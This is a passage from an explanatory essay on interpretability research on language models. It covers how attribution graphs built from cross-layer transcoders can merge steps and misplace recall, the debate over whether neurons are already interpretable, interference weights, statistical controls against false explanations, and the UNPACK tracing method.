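The first neuron handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. Suppose the training data contains $x = 3$ so often that a transcoder learns a feature that is active only at 3 and writes 3. The transcoder makes no error at that input, but the graph would show a stored answer where the model applied a general rule. Someone using the graph to distinguish recall from calculation, as with "36+59=95", would wrongly conclude that the model had recalled the answer.

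Researchers can tell two mechanisms apart by changing something and checking whether both respond in the same way. In the first of two such tests, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered every effect correctly. For roughly bell-shaped data, this means the graph orders about three in four pairs of effects correctly. Influence scores were also better than direct edges or activations alone at predicting how much a feature affected the output.

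This is decent evidence that the graphs identify which features matter. But a rank correlation compares order, not amounts, so we can't conclude from it that a passage supplied, say, three-fifths of an answer's logit.

The other test was quantitative. The researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, but its size could be wildly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause this. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model scales it back down, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the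 old denominator.

Predictions from a graph are therefore most reliable for effects a few layers away, but finding the source of an output usually means tracing effects over longer distances, back to a word in the prompt. This problem would affect the test proposed earlier for overdetermined answers, which blocks one source and compares the fall in log-probability with the graph's prediction. If the prediction failed, researchers would have to work out whether the graph was wrong about the source or only about the size of a distant effect.

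### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the graph from ordinary transcoders, largely because the CLT merged the chain of Copenhagen features. Merging makes the graph easier to read. It also avoids the risk of losing the trace, since a seven-step chain breaks if the transcoders are missing one of its features, while a single feature can write to many layers directly.

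But the CLT also did not show how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues don't determine whether this reinforcement happens in the original model, which the ordinary transcoders also only imitate.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) tests the problem on a toy model with a known circuit that computes Boolean functions in several steps. CLTs could rewrite this deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones, which gave the correct output but left out the intermediate steps.

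A simple case shows why training can favour this. Suppose layer 1 of a model computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines the result with C. A faithful CLT needs one feature for each step. But if A, B and C are all present at layer 1, a single feature there can detect all three and write the final result straight into layer 2's output. Using one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Lange and colleagues confirmed that common sparsity penalties can push CLTs to merge steps in this way. They also found preliminary signs of it in real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

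In the Qwen CLT from Zhuo and colleagues, the last layer averaged only 0.9 active features of its own per token, because features from earlier layers reconstructed part of that layer's output. If the model recalled a fact in one of its last layers, the graph might place the recall much earlier.

This also casts some doubt on the Dallas graph, in which one route to "Austin" went through Texas and a shortcut skipped it. The shortcut might be real, since models can memorise whole associations, or it might be a Texas step that the CLT compressed. The swap that produced "Sacramento" supports the route through Texas but doesn't test the shortcut. A graph of the same prompt built from ordinary transcoders, or from the model's own neurons, would help to show whether the shortcut is real.

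### Groups drawn by hand

The diagrams people usually see are simpler than the pruned graphs because researchers have combined similar features into groups. Some groups don't match any single feature in the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. They found only features active on some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs were even narrower. A group labelled "say during" would be the researchers' own summary of many specialised features, with different ones active on different prompts.

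Grouping can also remove the most important evidence of where an output comes from. Suppose a researcher groups features that detect the written word "basketball" with features that represent the sport. The word activates this group directly in the Priya graph, whose prompt states her sport, while the name activates it in the Jordan graph. If the diagram then omits the tokens to save space, the two graphs look alike, even though only Priya's prompt contains the answer.

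Ameisen and colleagues measure how complete their pruned graphs are, but deliberately don't do so for the simplified diagrams, which leave out necessary but dull parts such as features for "this is a maths problem". They leave readers to judge whether the groups of features make sense. That seems fair for an illustration of how a model might work, but someone should check the full graph for omitted paths before relying on a diagram to decide where an answer came from.

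### Neurons or learned features

Reconstruction errors and skipped steps both arise because researchers replace the model's neurons with learned features. They accepted these problems because neurons seemed unreadable. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this view was mistaken, or at least that it no longer holds for current models.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the broadest case. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the image-recognition circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron reads the combination back out. The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that come to detect related things during training. For example, one neuron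 first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

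The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more precise. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate feedforward blocks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which let a judge model tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The 73% result is more impressive than the 95% one, because telling relevant passages from random text is fairly easy.

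Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. The count of unrelated concepts excludes cases like the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel, because it adds only one concept each time, even though it serves unrelated facts. Neurons look closer to having a single meaning when judged by what they write than by what activates them. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually less accurate at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

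When Ameisen and colleagues built graphs from neurons above an activation threshold, these did much worse than transcoder graphs on every measure they used. Arora and colleagues dispute that neurons are worse in general, reporting that feedforward neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAE features. They used the activations of the neurons themselves. Earlier studies often used the feedforward layer's output instead, which matters because that output already mixes the contributions of all the neurons.

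inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied to Goodfire with measurements from 23 open models. The post fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models.

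The same reply found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if they are all ranked together. Part of the apparent tidiness may also come from how expert models sort tokens. In two such models, neurons looked selective mainly because each expert received similar tokens. The post did not yet include a test of this in the model that Goodfire studied.

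In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work and expects at least some of it to transfer to the leading companies' unpublished architectures, but points out that nobody outside those companies knows whether it does.

A graph's readability depends both on whether people can understand individual neurons, which Goodfire's results mostly concern, and on how many they would have to understand, which the first reply concerns. The best Qwen CLT uses 360 features per token, far fewer than 286,000 neurons, but it leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, while the neurons keep the loss almost unchanged. The CLT and neuron figures also come from different models. The circuits in Arora and colleagues' work suggest that a small subset of neurons is often enough for a particular task, so pruning should often leave a graph with far fewer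 than 286,000 neurons.

Neurons are attractive for tracing sources mainly because they belong to the original model. A graph that kept every neuron would have no reconstruction errors, because it would not need to reconstruct anything, and it could not merge the steps of several layers into one feature. It would still have no node for memory, and someone would still have to check whether the words at the start of each path state the answer or only cue it.

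### Large weights that do not matter

Even with good features or readable neurons, some connections between them may not be meaningful. Superposition can produce large weights between unrelated features, called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was the main reason Anthropic's team began to study attribution graphs. An edge in an attribution graph is a weight multiplied by an activation, so a large weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing.

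In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson identified interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to rewrite the model as about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

In one example, the model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by adding "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Tokens and outputs need no interpretation, so bad features can't be the cause of this mismatch.

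To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. If a weight adds $c$ to the logit of one token whose probability is $p$, its effectiveness is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[c^2\, p\,(1-p)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the text. Suppose one weight adds 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and another adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their values are about 0.0008 and 0.105. The weight that adds four times as much is about 130 times less effective, because the token it favours was never a serious candidate.

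Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while the middle of the range was a mix of helpful and harmful ones. But the cleaned-up model was still far from simple. In a random sample, tens of per cent of the weights were clearly helpful, or tens of millions in a model that began with 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that improving the units would help interpretability more than improving the filters.

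Flow graphs are the most vulnerable to this problem because they rely on the similarity of directions without checking whether the model uses the connection. Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem, but not all of it. For example, the token "IN" is active in "ACETYLCHOLINE", so its weight to "utions" raises that logit. A graph that included "utions" as a candidate output would show a strong edge, and a reader might look for a reason that doesn't exist.

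The example also shows that an answer may not come from any single path. The direct path from "IN" scored " Mrs" highest, the attention path scored "ely" highest, and the feedforward path scored "ATION" highest. The model output "E" because all three paths scored it fairly highly. An overdetermined answer is the opposite case, since either source would have been enough alone.

### Controls against false explanations

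In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, finding apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They point to earlier work in which probes, SAEs and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

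One proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would test it against specific alternatives, state how uncertain it is, and check whether the available evidence is enough to single out one explanation, a property called identifiability.

Testing the claim that a graph shows an answer coming from a passage would require several additional checks. One would be to build graphs for a copy of the model with random weights and see whether people who don't know which model they are looking at still find convincing paths. They might, because a word's embedding is present in the residual stream even in an untrained model, and some features will respond to it.

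Uncertainty is harder to assess. SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features, and transcoders presumably do too. Researchers could train several transcoders, build a graph from each and compare the passage's share of the influence. A range of 0.55 to 0.65 would support a conclusion about the source, but 0.2 to 0.8 would be too wide. Training several CLTs is expensive, so a partial substitute would be to reword the prompt and rebuild the graph, which takes less compute.

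Some graph studies already include controls of this kind. For example, Mao and colleagues compared the features in their memory circuits with random features at the same layers. Anthropic's case studies need a slightly different control, because the researchers tried interventions at a range of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Even if a group of features had no influence and its measured effects varied independently around zero, the largest of 18 measurements would average about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. Running the same search on random groups of the same size would show how large an effect to expect from selection alone.

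Identifiability is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of ordinary transcoders can both reproduce a model's output on a prompt but lead to different accounts of the steps behind it. Researchers should report both accounts if no test they can run rules either one out.

### A trace without a replacement model

Some of these difficulties disappear if the method needs no trained features. In May 2026, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, published UNPACK, which traces an output back to the prompt through the original model in a single run. It relies on the fact that attention and feedforward layers have the same general form:

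$$\phi(S)\,U$$

In an attention head, $S$ holds the scores for the positions it could read from, $\phi$ is softmax, and $U$ is what each position would contribute. In a feedforward layer, $S$ is the input to each neuron, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U$ is what each neuron writes.

The method starts with a component's contribution to the output's logit and divides it among the positions or neurons that supplied it. It then divides each of those amounts among the earlier components that raised the corresponding score in $S$. It can do this because the residual stream is a sum, so the scores are sums too. For example, suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit for "Alice", and 80% of this comes from the position of "Alice" in the prompt. That position gets 1.6. If an earlier head supplied three-quarters of the attention score there, that head gets 1.2 and the token's embedding gets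 0.4. The process repeats until the whole contribution has been traced to the prompt.

Standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they assign credit only through the information that heads move between positions. UNPACK also assigns credit for determining which positions the heads attend to. The fullest version traces credit through the query, key and value, and gives each a third by convention rather than measurement.

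Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". On 100 such prompts, one version gave the most credit to the correct name 97% of the time. Other versions did far worse, and the weakest scored 1%, mostly because the credit collected at a special token at the start of the text. The researchers chose the best version partly from these results, but it then ranked the correct name first on every prompt in a new set of models, Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

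A method could pass this test just by crediting any word that matches the output, so Chen and colleagues also traced the wrong answer, "Bob", which appears twice. Earlier research had shown that GPT-2 detects the repetition at the second "Bob" and, as a result, suppresses the name. UNPACK gave the first "Bob" 22.2% of the credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the second "Bob" position received 23.9% when it was the word being traced and 8.7% when an unrelated name was being traced. The method therefore distinguishes two copies of the same word by their roles in the computation, which word matching could not do.

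UNPACK also recovered three known connections between groups of heads and identified whether each worked through the query, key or value. It has no reconstruction errors or invented features, but its nodes are whole heads and feedforward layers, so it can't show whether an intermediate step represents Texas or basketball. Chen and colleagues warn that feedforward layers and early heads get large scores simply because many paths run through them. The method also describes what the model computed but doesn't predict how the model would respond to a change, so researchers would still need to intervene on the model to check the results.

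All the tests used one task, whose answers are always in the prompt. Nobody has yet shown how UNPACK handles an answer the model must recall, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan's sport. UNPACK ultimately assigns all credit to the words of the prompt, so it would presumably divide the credit between "Jordan" and "sport" and again give none to the fact stored in the weights.
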